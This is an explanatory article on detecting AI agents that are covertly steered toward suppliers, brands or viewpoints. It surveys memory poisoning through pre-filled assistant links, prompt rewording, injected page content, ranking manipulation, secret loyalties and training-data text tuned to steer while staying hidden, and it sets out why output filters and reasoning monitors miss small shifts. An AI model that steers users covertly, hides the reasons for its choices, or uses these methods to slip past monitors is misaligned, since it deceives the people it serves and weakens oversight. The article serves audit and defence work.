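# Detecting AI agents that are slightly steered rather than openly hijacked

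## What slight steering is and how it differs from a hijack

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out tasks by taking actions as well as writing text. It can search, open files, compare offers, send emails and place orders. Companies now let agents make decisions that used to need a person's judgment, such as which supplier gets an order or which software package goes into a product, so anyone who can influence those decisions stands to gain. In a hijack, the agent abandons its task and visibly does something else. In slight steering, the agent continues its task, but its choices shift by a small, plausible amount toward some interest without the user's knowledge.

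Researchers have named the main ways an agent's behaviour gets distorted. A prompt injection is text that an agent treats as an instruction although nobody with authority over the agent gave it. An indirect prompt injection sits in a web page, email or file that the agent opens while working. Recommendation poisoning uses such injections to plant a lasting preference for some firm. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only under a certain condition, called the trigger, such as a single word in the request. In activation steering, someone with access to a model's internals adds a chosen pattern of numbers to its internal signals, called activations, while it runs. This shifts the output without changing the prompt or the trained weights. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to. Training can produce it without anyone planning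 it, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

Hijacks are better studied than slight steering and easier to score. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US standards agency, describes tests in AgentDojo, a set of simulated work environments built at ETH Zurich. The user gives the agent a legitimate task, but the data the agent reads contains an attack that directs it to a malicious one. NIST added malicious tasks such as sending all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient or running a program from an untrusted address. The hijack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. A single run can be enough to show a hijack, because no reading of the user's request would include sending all their files to a stranger. One success can also be enough for the attacker, and when NIST tried five such attacks 25 times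 each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

*A Finger on the Scale* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks that change what an agent does from attacks that change how it decides. Slight steering is the second kind. The paper studies Skills, which are reusable instruction files that tell an agent how to handle a certain kind of task and are often written by outside parties. A Skill has what the paper calls Skill Policy Integrity if the behaviour it produces stays faithful to its declared function and to the objective the user authorised, so that any change in behaviour traces back to something relevant to the task. An undisclosed outside objective violates this property when it systematically influences the agent, even if the task, the available actions and the output format stay the same. In the paper's shopping test, a doctored Skill raised one brand's share of the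 recommendations from 37% to 81%, and every answer was still a valid product from the list. That increase is large because the researchers were trying to produce a large effect, but the definition doesn't mention size, and an attacker who wanted to avoid detection could aim for a smaller one.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a similar threat, in which a seller controls only the content attached to its own product. The agent's proposal can remain relevant to the task, factually grounded and within the agent's ordinary permissions, and the user still makes the final choice, but the agent's help now serves a different objective. The study is limited to products that do not clearly conflict with the user's core requirements. Slight steering fits such cases because it needs a choice among several options, each of which the agent could defend.

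Steering is easier to notice when the task has a clear right answer. SecurityWeek's *The Hidden Instructions That Can Hijack AI Agents* relays a case from the security firm Bowbridge, in which an agent had to find the cheapest of several supplier quotes. One quote carried a hidden instruction in its metadata, and the agent recommended that supplier although it was the most expensive. The case falls somewhere between steering and a hijack, because the agent stole nothing and did deliver a recommendation, but anyone who compared the quotes could see that it was wrong.

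### A purchasing agent with five suppliers

In an invented example, a company's purchasing agent orders goods from five suppliers, A to E, all equally suitable in price, quality and delivery time. The baseline rate, p0, is how often the agent makes a given choice without steering. For supplier A, it is 20%. When someone steers the agent, it picks A in 23% of cases. The shift, d, is the steered rate minus the baseline rate, here 3 percentage points.

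Over 1,000 orders, A can expect about 230 instead of 200. A's share rises by 3 percentage points, but A gets 15% more orders, so it matters which unit a figure uses. Each of the 230 orders is defensible. About 200 of them would have gone to A anyway, and nothing in the paperwork distinguishes the other 30.

The example uses an even share, one in five, as its baseline for simplicity. Real agents favor some options even without steering. With an unaltered Skill, the six models that Li and colleagues tested on shopping recommended the brand in question in 31% to 51% of runs, depending on the model. An auditor who assumed an even split would have wrongly concluded that these agents had been steered. The baseline also affects how much a single choice can reveal. In a second test by Li and colleagues, on choosing a Python software package, their main model never picked the target package in 150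 clean runs, so even a handful of picks would have looked odd. In the shopping test, the brand already appeared in more than a third of the answers, so one more recommendation for it would have been almost no evidence of steering.

Suppose an auditor has the agent place 1,000 independent test orders and raises an alarm if A receives 222 or more. An unsteered agent will reach 222 by chance a little under 5% of the time. This probability of flagging an unsteered agent is the test's false-alarm rate, or alpha. An agent steered to give A 23% of its orders will reach 222 about 74% of the time. The probability of flagging an agent steered by a stated amount is the test's power.

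Passing an audit means little unless we know what size of shift the audit had a good chance of catching. The same test on the same 1,000 orders has a power of only about 19% against a shift of 1 point instead of 3, so an agent steered that lightly would pass roughly four audits in five.

### Small everywhere, and large but rare

So far the steering has acted on every order. It need not. Suppose it acts only when an order contains a trigger, say a delivery address in one particular city. The share of decisions in which the trigger is present is the active fraction, f. If d is the shift within those decisions, the shift across all decisions is f × d, and the agent's overall rate of choosing A is

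p0 + f × d.

Very different kinds of steering can therefore produce the same total:

| Share of orders with the trigger (f) | A's share of those orders | Shift in those orders (d) | A's share of all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23% | 3 points | 23% |
| 30% | 30% | 10 points | 23% |
| 10% | 50% | 30 points | 23% |
| 5% | 80% | 60 points | 23% |

At the extreme, an agent that always picks A when it meets the trigger needs to meet it in only 3.75% of orders. Someone who looks only at A's share of the year's orders cannot tell these agents apart. A "small" shift can be a slight shift in every decision or a large shift in a few decisions that is small on average.

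The two kinds of shift call for different searches. When the shift is small but present everywhere, any reasonable sample of orders contains faint evidence of it, and the auditor has to collect enough orders to detect it. When the shift is large but rare, most orders contain no evidence, and an auditor whose test orders all go to cities that don't trigger the shift will measure A's share at 20% however many are placed. An auditor who knows the trigger needs few orders. Of 20 orders to the right city, the agent in the table's last row would give A about 16, while an unsteered agent would give it about 4.

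The average can also understate how much money the steering moves. If the 5% of orders that carry the trigger are the largest ones and make up half of the company's spending, supplier A gains 3 percentage points of the orders but 30 percentage points of the spending.

Research examples fall at different points along this range. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one particular actor. The models encourage users to take extreme harmful actions in favour of a specific politician, but only under narrow conditions, and otherwise behave as ordinary assistants. This behaviour is slight only in that it rarely appears.

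A milder case comes from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with openly available weights that is already in public use. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports the US security company's tests of the model. The model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when given plain coding tasks, and in 27.2% when told that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, which was irrelevant to the tasks. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50%. The 27.2% figure comes from 50 tasks run five times each, and CrowdStrike chose to highlight it from results for 121 different wordings, so its exact size is somewhat uncertain. CrowdStrike does report statistically significant effects for several wordings, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong.

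Even with the trigger present, most of the code was not vulnerable, and CrowdStrike says the harm was in the long-term average. The effect would be close to zero when averaged over all of a model's work. If one request in a hundred mentioned Tibet, a shift of 8.2 points in those requests would raise the overall rate of vulnerable code from 19% to about 19.08%.

### Steering without a steerer

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It finds an accident more plausible. Training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values may have taught it to associate certain names with negative traits, and that association may then have affected the code it wrote. If so, nobody set out to cause the shift. It is also hard to say who benefits, though easy to see who loses, so the case fits the definition of slight steering imperfectly.

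In another case, it emerged in July 2025 that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk was the obvious beneficiary, but xAI described the behaviour as unintended, so by its account nobody had steered the model. Users who asked such questions got answers tilted toward Musk's opinions, whether or not anyone at xAI had wanted that.

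Intent is therefore not part of the definition. An auditor can count how often the agent picks A with and without some feature of the task, but can't tell from those counts what anyone intended. The company that overpays or ships a security hole also suffers the same harm either way. Some catalogues of manipulative model behaviour do include purpose in their categories. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) gives many of its categories a "manipulation goal", such as covertly shaping purchases while appearing to offer neutral help, or holding users' attention by reinforcing what they already believe. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) instead describes what the output does: it subtly steers users toward specific choices, or it consistently favours certain political viewpoints. The second approach is more useful for measurement because an auditor can test whether output consistently favours something.

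Calling a shift steering should not require proof of intent, because proving intent is the hardest part of the investigation. Intent still matters once somebody has found a shift. A deliberate steerer, unlike an accident of training, can study the audit and adapt to it, and intent also affects who is liable and what to repair.

### When favouring a supplier is legitimate

Agents may have preferences, and many should. Suppose the purchasing company has a contract with supplier A for a volume discount. The operator, who deploys the agent and writes its standing instructions, tells it to prefer A when offers are otherwise equal, and the staff who use the agent know this. The agent now picks A in 60% of cases. This is much further from an even split than the 3-point departure in the steered case, but it is not steering because the users know about the preference.

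However, disclosure has to reach the right people. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tests customer-service assistants under several standing instructions. One tells the assistant to get the customer to a certain option. Another adds that it must hide this objective and write as a neutral adviser would. A third replaces the order to hide the objective with a statement that it is company policy, approved by management and the legal team. That approval may settle matters inside the company, but it doesn't inform customers, who don't ordinarily see an assistant's standing instructions. Similarly, if the firm that sells the purchasing agent had a private deal with A, its lawyers' consent would not make the resulting preference a disclosed one.

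*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the same distinction for whole models. If a developer openly documents a loyalty, for example in a published specification of how the model should behave, governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with it. They can't deal with a loyalty that is undisclosed, so the paper argues for technical ways to find it. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a sentence deep in the terms of service is a kind of disclosure, but it is debatable whether it really informs the user.

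A disclosed preference changes the auditor's baseline. The contract with A belongs in the instructions of the unsteered comparison agent, so p0 becomes 60% and the auditor measures any shift from there. The contract also makes steering harder to notice. If the agent picks A in 63% of cases, staff can point to the contract to explain why A is chosen so often, and it does explain all but 3 percentage points.

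## Who can steer an agent in use, and how

Anyone investigating the 3 percentage points that the contract with supplier A doesn't explain needs a list of the people who could have caused them. Few outsiders can change the model's weights directly, although someone who gets material into its training data may plant a preference there. Far more people can influence the agent's context, which is the text it has when it makes a choice. They can do so through four channels: notes saved from earlier sessions, the wording of the request and standing instructions, the pages the agent retrieves, and the ranking system that usually decides which pages those are. For the purchasing agent, these might be a saved note about good suppliers, the order template, A's catalogue page and a marketplace's search results.

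### Stored memory

Many assistants save facts and preferences from one conversation and add them to the context of later ones. One saved sentence can therefore affect many decisions, long after the user has forgotten where it came from. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant such sentences through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

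Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 different prompts of this kind in AI-related links in email traffic. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools that generate the buttons, so companies need no particular skill to try it.

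There is much less evidence that these attempts work. Microsoft used a made-up website to show that, after a user clicked the button, an assistant's memory could list the site as a trusted source. It noted that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred. It did not measure how many users clicked, how many assistants saved the entry, or how far later recommendations moved from a baseline. Its story of a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

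In laboratory tests, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MEMORY Wins All*, got opinions from planted social media comments into an agent's memory. In two of their four tasks, at least 96% of answers on six smaller models and 91% on GPT-5.5 then followed the planted opinion. These rates don't measure how much the answers changed from those the models would give without the planted comments.

Microsoft suggests finding the links by searching email, chat and click logs for AI assistant URLs whose pre-filled prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted source" or "in future conversations". The auditor still has to check the memory itself, because a match in the email log shows only that someone received the link, and a match in the click log shows only that someone opened it. The search would also miss the comments in Seo and colleagues' test, which read as ordinary opinions and contained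 no instruction.

Seo and colleagues propose a filter that caught 82.1% of planted memory entries and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. In a memory of 500 entries, 5 of them planted, it would catch about 4 and flag about 28 harmless ones. A person could read through these in an hour. Microsoft advises users to delete entries they don't recognise. That is sensible for users, but an investigator should copy the memory first, because the entry and its date may be the only evidence of who planted it.

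### The wording of prompts

People often use prompts they did not write. Chatbots suggest them, websites collect them, and some tools rewrite a user's request to improve it. In *LLM Whisperer*, Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone who supplies prompts could promote a brand by replacing a few words with synonyms. They reworded each of 449 shopping questions in 77 product categories, and 75 questions on social and political topics, to favour various targets. They then collected 1,000 answers per prompt from six small open models: Llama 2, two versions of Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen.

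The largest rise in how often a model mentioned the target was 78.3 percentage points. The average rise was far smaller, between 0.43 and 2.05 points for brands, depending on the model, and between 0.26 and 1.68 points for social and political targets. These averages leave out targets that the original prompt almost never produced or produced more than half the time. The maximum is the best result from more than 13,000 altered prompts, so it is a better guide to what a provider could achieve by testing thousands of prompts and publishing only the ones that work than to the effect of a typical synonym. For example, changing "ultimate" to "premier" in a question about gas stations raised how often Gemma mentioned Shell from 10.3% to 57.4%.

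Some altered prompts also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers had not used to find them, but for most pairs of models, the effects on one were only weakly related to the effects on the other. All of these models are old now. An auditor should measure the effect on the agent in question rather than rely on this study's figures.

Users mostly did not notice the alterations. Lin and colleagues showed 845 people either an original or an altered prompt, along with an answer to it, in six product categories where the alteration had been especially effective. The two groups' responses were statistically equivalent in 42 of 48 comparisons, which covered clarity, satisfaction, whether the prompt seemed biased toward a brand, and similar measures. But with the altered prompts, the share of people who would pick the target brand rose from 25% to 57% for televisions and from 11% to 41% for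 parcel delivery. The rise was significant in four of the six categories. For laptops it was under 2 percentage points and could easily be chance.

However, no participant saw both versions of a prompt. A company that stores both the text its employee typed and the text that reached the model can compare them, which is much easier than spotting a suspicious adjective in a single version.

A difference between two wordings is poor evidence of steering. When Lin and colleagues compared ordinary paraphrases of the same shopping question, how often a model mentioned a given brand differed by an average of 3.6 to 18.6 points, depending on the model. For one pair of questions about pressure cookers, the rate went from 0% to 100%. Innocent rewording changes how often a model mentions a brand more than the typical synonym attack does. An auditor would have better grounds for suspicion if one provider's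 edits kept favouring the same brand across many unrelated prompts.

The prompt also includes the operator's standing instructions and Skills, like the doctored one that more than doubled a brand's share of recommendations. A user can sometimes override such wording. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and found that a short user request, about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words), removed the effect in all of them. The paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception. For other products, a tester could add a similar request to some of the agent's tasks and see whether its favourite changes. If it doesn't, the preference may still come from another channel, because instructions do much less against some of those.

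### What the retrieved pages contain

A seller usually controls only its own page, but that can be enough to steer an agent when the options are close. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of test cases in which an agent chooses among five options, one slightly better than the rest. In the shopping cases, for example, the best product meets every requirement and the others each miss one. The researchers attached a biasing phrase to one of the weaker options and counted how often the model still chose the best. They used 200 cases each for shopping, hiring and the review of academic papers, and their main models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

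In shopping, a claim of high sales reduced accuracy by at least 18.5 points on all four models. In hiring, an invented endorsement from an authority reduced it by between 5.5 points on DeepSeek-R1 and 42 on Gemini 3 Pro. But moving a weaker option to the start or end of the list changed accuracy by no more than 3.5 points in any of the three fields, and claiming that a job candidate already had a competing offer didn't reduce accuracy on any model.

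The small differences are weak evidence because the baselines are unstable. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on unaltered hiring cases ranged from 56.5% to 91% across tests. A loss of accuracy also doesn't show that the model shifted toward a beneficiary, since a confused model may switch to some third option. For GPT-4o in hiring, Tang and colleagues also counted how often the model chose the candidate with the false endorsement, and that share rose from 13% to 26.5%.

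They then repeated the hiring test with the best candidate ahead on two criteria instead of one. The same endorsement now raised the weaker candidate's share only from 0% to 0.5%. This is probably the study's most useful result for an auditor, because it shows that an agent can look immune on tasks with a clear winner and still be easy to push when the options are nearly tied, as the purchasing company's five suppliers are. Test cases should therefore come from close decisions.

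Persuasion that looks ordinary can also work better than an open instruction. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and altered one of them. With the original documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the target brand in its top two in 26% of 50 runs. That rate rose to 70% when the altered document contained exaggerated praise and a self-awarded top ranking, but fell to 8% when it contained an explicit instruction to the model instead. The explicit instruction also lowered the brand's rate on Claude Opus 4.6, from 54% to 8%, but raised it on GPT-4o-mini, from 17% to 40%.

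A filter that looks for instructions would pass the document that produced the 70%. Where the figure fell to 8%, the Claude models ranked other brands higher without refusing the instruction or commenting on it. A competitor could therefore plant an instruction that praises a rival in order to push that rival down, so an investigator cannot assume that the brand named in a planted text is the beneficiary.

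These effects are large, and the researchers designed their tests to bring them out. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to everyday selling. In a simulated store with eight products per category, an AI seller made small edits to a product's description, using data on competitors' sales. The product's share of purchases rose by 2.5 to 6 points on average, depending on which model did the shopping, and the gain was statistically significant in a quarter of the experiments. These gains are about the size of supplier A's 3 points.

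*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested published methods for making a page more appealing to a language model, such as using a more authoritative tone or adding statistics, on more than 1,900 queries. Most had no significant effect on how early the model cited the page, and the gains shrank as more page owners used the same method. The results may differ from those of Tang and colleagues because a false sales figure gives the model a reason to prefer the product and a change of tone doesn't. Puerto and colleagues also measured the order of citations rather than a final choice.

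### Which pages the agent gets to see

Puerto and colleagues found that a document's position in the model's context mattered far more than any of the rewriting methods. The search engine, marketplace or retrieval system that supplies the documents controls that position.

Allouah and colleagues measured how a product's position affects an agent's choice by randomly shuffling the eight products in their store, which were shown in two rows of four. All three models they tested favored the top row, but their column preferences differed. For eight identical products, the fitted coefficients imply that GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4%, compared with 12.5% each under an even split. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the top-left product only about 11% of the time and the one to its right about 27%. A marketplace that moved a product from bottom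 right to top left could therefore make a GPT-4.1 agent about 33 percentage points more likely to choose it, without changing the listing. Telling the agent to ignore position made no significant difference.

Position preferences can also change without anyone steering the agent. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one. A buyer's records would show a sudden shift toward certain sellers on the day of the update. The log should therefore include the exact model version used for each decision.

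A ranking system also determines what the agent never sees. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) separated the effect of this selection from the effect of order. The study used 100 synthetic posts about remote work, with views spread evenly from strong support for the office to strong support for working from home. None contained an instruction to the agent. In each run, the agent read 50 posts, five at a time, and then recommended a company policy: full return to the office, a hybrid arrangement or remote-first.

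With a balanced selection of posts, the small model Llama 3.2-3B recommended remote-first in all 50 runs. When 40 of the 50 posts favoured the office and the other 10 were neutral, it recommended the hybrid policy in 34 of 50 runs, a shift of 68 percentage points. Usman also kept the balanced selection and changed only the order, putting the pro-office posts last in some runs and the pro-remote posts last in others. The difference between the two orders was less than a tenth as large as that shift and not statistically significant.

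Gemma 4, another small model, recommended the hybrid policy in every run, whatever it read. Usman also gave one-sided sets of 45 posts to three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's Codex agent and asked each for six decisions. None of the 18 effects was significant after correction for the number of tests. But with only 20 runs per condition, the study could have missed moderate shifts, and Usman does not treat the result as proof that these agents are robust.

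The two findings on order are compatible. Allouah and colleagues' agents had to pick one item from a list of similar ones, while Usman's had to form an overall judgment from everything they read. Tang and colleagues' lists always contained a better option, which may explain why position mattered so little in that study. Order seems to matter most when an agent has to pick one of several items and has no good reason to prefer any of them.

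Selection is hard to police because the agent is responding to the evidence as it should. If most of the evidence favours the office, a sensible reader moves toward the office. The mistake is treating a skewed sample as a fair one, which can't be detected from any single post. Usman warned agents that an untrusted ranking system might have overrepresented one viewpoint, but the warning had no reliable effect across seven open models. Tang and colleagues had more success with warnings about page content. A general alert in GPT-4o's instructions reduced the damage from false sales claims from 19.5 points to 8.5.

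An auditor can use a short test to check how exposed an agent is to one-sided content. Usman gave each model five posts that leaned one way, then five that leaned the other, and compared the decisions. Across 18 combinations of model and decision, the test flagged 9 of the 13 in which longer one-sided sets later caused a material shift, and none of the other 5. Because it missed 4 of the 13, an agent that passes may still be exposed. All of this evidence comes from one topic, so an auditor would need to build new sets of documents to test agents on another, such as supplier reviews.

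### What to record

Memories, web pages and rankings all change, often within hours, so the agent has to save copies of them when it makes a decision. With a complete record, an investigator can later replay the decision with one part removed. Most logs have incomplete ranking data because they include the pages the agent opened but not the candidates the ranking system left out.

Most of the experiments behind the sizes in the table looked for large effects or used close decisions, so the sizes indicate how far each channel can move an agent.

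| Channel | Who controls it | Size of shift in tests | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Anyone whose link the user clicks or whose content the agent saves | Not measured in real use; in Seo and colleagues' tests, 91% or more of answers followed the planted opinion in two tasks | Dated copies of the memory, with the session and source behind each entry; clicks on links that open an assistant |
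| Prompt wording | Prompt libraries and rewriting tools, authors of Skills, the operator | Lin and colleagues: 0.4 to 2 points on average for brands, 78 at most | The text the user typed, the text the model received, and every version of the standing instructions and Skills |
| Retrieved content | Sellers and other page owners | Puerto and colleagues: mostly none; Allouah and colleagues: 2.5 to 6 points on average; Paeng: up to 44 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The full text of each page as the agent received it |
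| Ranking and selection | Search engines, marketplaces, whoever runs the retrieval system | Allouah and colleagues: about 33 points between two positions on GPT-4.1; Usman: 68 points on one small model, none on another | All candidates with their positions, including those the agent never saw, and the version of the ranking system |

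## Why checks on single outputs miss small shifts

A company that keeps these records usually uses software to check them one at a time, often while the agent is still working. These single-output checks suit hijacks, where one bad action can be enough to reveal the problem. They miss small shifts because an unsteered agent could also have placed any one of the steered orders.

### What the checks look for

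A refusal test sends the agent requests it should turn down, such as requests for help with fraud, and counts how often it complies. A purchasing agent should not refuse to order from an approved supplier, so it can pass every refusal test and still favour supplier A. Similarly, the sycophantic GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's review before release.

Content filters examine the text that goes into or comes out of a model. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists their targets as toxic content, malicious prompts and risky tool calls. An order for A contains only a name, a quantity and a price. A filter might catch a hidden instruction on A's catalogue page, but it would probably pass exaggerated praise like that in Paeng's test.

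Anomaly monitors look for unusual behaviour over a whole task. Liu and colleagues trained one on transcripts from a set of more than 60,000, half of which had a deliberately inserted fault. In the faulty transcripts, the agent failed the task, wasted steps, or carried on when it should have stopped. An agent that orders from A does none of these things. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes another kind of monitor, TraceAegis, which checks new runs against templates learned from recorded ones. A fifth of the purchasing agent's normal orders go to A, so another order to A fits the template. If the company built its templates after the steering began, even a 23% share for A would look normal.

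Many developers now use a second language model to monitor an agent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes monitors that review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and that can block an action before it does harm. The report calls an agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. With slight steering, no single order is undesirable. The harm lies in how often the agent chooses A, which can't be seen in one transcript.

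### How much one order can reveal

The steered agent picks A 23% of the time and the unsteered agent 20%. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. For a single order that goes to A, it is 0.23 / 0.20 = 1.15.

A single order barely changes how strongly the company should suspect that its agent is steered. Suppose the company starts with a 1% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 99. An order for A multiplies those odds by 1.15, which raises the suspicion to about 1.15%. An order for any other supplier instead multiplies the starting odds by 0.77 / 0.80, or about 0.96, which lowers the suspicion to about 0.96%.

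If the agent normally picked A in 1% of cases and steering raised that to 4%, the shift would still be 3 points, but the ratio would be 4, and a single order for A would raise the suspicion of steering to almost 4%. If the company had a contract with A and steering raised the agent's rate of picking it from 60% to 63%, the ratio would be only 1.05. A steerer is therefore least likely to be caught when promoting something the agent already chooses often.

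The agent that gives A 80% of the orders for one particular city produces a ratio of 4 each time it sends A an order for that city. An auditor who doesn't know that the city matters would again calculate a ratio of 1.15.

The orders that A gains through steering make up (0.23 − 0.20) / 0.23, or about 13%, of its total. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure, which comes from epidemiology and is called the excess fraction. Under the paper's assumptions, steering influenced at least that share of A's orders, because it may also have contributed to orders that A would have won anyway. Comparing the two rates can't show which orders make up the 13%, so the paper draws conclusions only about sets of responses.

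### What a stricter monitor would cost

The company could make its monitor sensitive enough to flag every order for A. Suppose it runs 100 purchasing agents, one of them steered, and each places 1,000 orders. The 99 unsteered agents would set off about 19,800 alarms and the steered one about 230. Only 1.15% of the alarms would come from the steered agent, the same figure as before. About 30 of the steered agent's alarms would be for orders that A gained through steering, so a reviewer would have to read about 670 flagged orders for each of these, and would see nothing wrong with it.

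Flagging fewer orders doesn't help. If the monitor flagged a random 1% of the orders for A, it would raise about 200 alarms, but the steered agent's share of them would stay the same. The monitor needs some other feature that distinguishes steered orders from ordinary ones.

A theorem in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) puts a limit on any such monitor. The paper is about telling AI-written text from human text, but the result holds for any two sources of output. It uses the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of outputs. It measures a detector by its AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random output from one source than to a random output from the other, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For every detector,

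AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The total variation distance (TV) between the two purchasing agents is 0.03, so no monitor that judges one order at a time can score above about 0.53. Flagging A scores 0.515. A score of 0.9 would require a TV above 0.5.

This limit assumes that the steering changes only which supplier the agent picks. A monitor could do better if the steering also changes how the agent writes about A, because the outputs then differ by more than 3 points, or if the monitor can read the web page or saved note that caused the choice. The limit also applies only to one output at a time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that any difference between two sources becomes detectable with enough samples, but a monitor that judges each order separately ignores the evidence from earlier ones.

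### Asking a reviewer whether something is wrong

A person or another agent might notice something that a filter would miss. Choi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Choice*, presented at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. They used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents the system fetches for it. In the manipulated version, they poisoned some sources and gave the model standing instructions to reframe the evidence strategically. People and agents then used the system to make decisions in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the right answer.

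Manipulation lowered accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for people and 28 for agents. Even after disclosure, only 60% of people in the manipulated condition recognised the manipulation. The false-positive rate was 30% for people and 48% for agents. These effects are far larger than a 3-point shift, yet much of the manipulation went unrecognised.

False positives would make either kind of reviewer hard to use. If one system in 100 is manipulated, a reviewer that catches every manipulated system but wrongly suspects 48% of the others will be right in only about 2% of the cases it flags. A person who recognises 60% of manipulated systems and wrongly suspects 30% of the others will be right about as rarely. These rates come from one synthetic setting, and real rates would depend on the task.

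After receiving new evidence, 93% of agents corrected their initial decisions, compared with 40% of people. Giving a reviewing agent an independent set of quotes and asking it to choose again may therefore be more useful than asking it whether the first set looks manipulated. The new quotes would have to come from a source the steerer doesn't control.

### Stronger steering is easier to see

A steerer who wants a larger effect usually has to leave clearer evidence. Ye, Chavan and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for text added to a model's training data in *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining*. They chose a target answer for each question in a multiple-choice set, trained a small model on text meant to favour the targets, and asked the questions again. Some of the text stayed close to the original question, while the concept-chaining text favoured the target only indirectly.

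The steer ratio measures the effect as the share of questions on which the trained model's most common answer in 11 attempts was the target. Two other measures show how visible the steering was. The leakage gap is the distance between 50%, the level of chance, and the score of a statistical test for whether a given text was in the training data. Inferability is the share of texts from which another model, given the question and its options, could pick out the target.

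| Training text | Steer ratio | Leakage gap | Inferability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the question | 39.7% | 22.8 points | 75.9% |
| A different question with similar reasoning | 25.3% | 13.3 points | 38.1% |
| Indirect text, before optimisation | 25.9% | 8.8 points | 10.6% |
| Indirect text, optimised to steer and stay hidden | 30.0% | 2.7 points | 15.1% |

The paraphrases steered most and were also the easiest to spot. The optimised indirect text had a steer ratio about 10 points lower than the paraphrases, but its inferability was 15%, compared with 76% for the paraphrases. The contrast was sharper for human readers, who identified the target from 86% of the paraphrases and 4% of the optimised texts in a sample of 50 questions.

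However, a skilled steerer can get more effect than a careless one for the same visibility. Optimisation both raised the steer ratio of the indirect text and reduced its leakage gap, although it made the target slightly easier to infer.

A steer ratio of 30% also means a shift of less than 30 points, because it includes questions on which the model would have picked the target anyway. The comparison has no figure for the model before training. The row for similar questions is a rough substitute, and against it the paraphrases gained about 14 points and the optimised text about 5. The study used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and only questions on which that model was already split between answers. Tang and colleagues found that agents were easiest to push when the options were close.

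### When written reasoning helps

Most current agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads this reasoning might see the agent mention the influence. Whether this works depends mainly on how the influence reaches the agent and how much reasoning the agent needs to act on it.

Written reasons can be plausible and still leave out what changed the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed in the applicant's stated religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. That shift is about the size of supplier A's, and no one is known to have planned it. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped. In one pair with identical finances, it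 treated the debt as decisive in one answer and as outweighed by other strengths in the other. A loan officer who read either answer alone would have no reason to object.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) compares two ways of delivering the same influence to seven reasoning models. In one, the prompt mentioned an irrelevant detail in passing, such as criticism of an airline's labour practices. In the other, the prompt told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the models' reasoning. The table gives the share of changed answers, or of significantly shifted ratings, in which the monitor detected the influence.

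| Task | Detail mentioned in passing | Instruction to use the detail and hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choice between two options | 16% | 62% |
| Rating essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 57% | 68% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions, with a pattern in the example answers | 5% for six models, 75% for the seventh | 60% |
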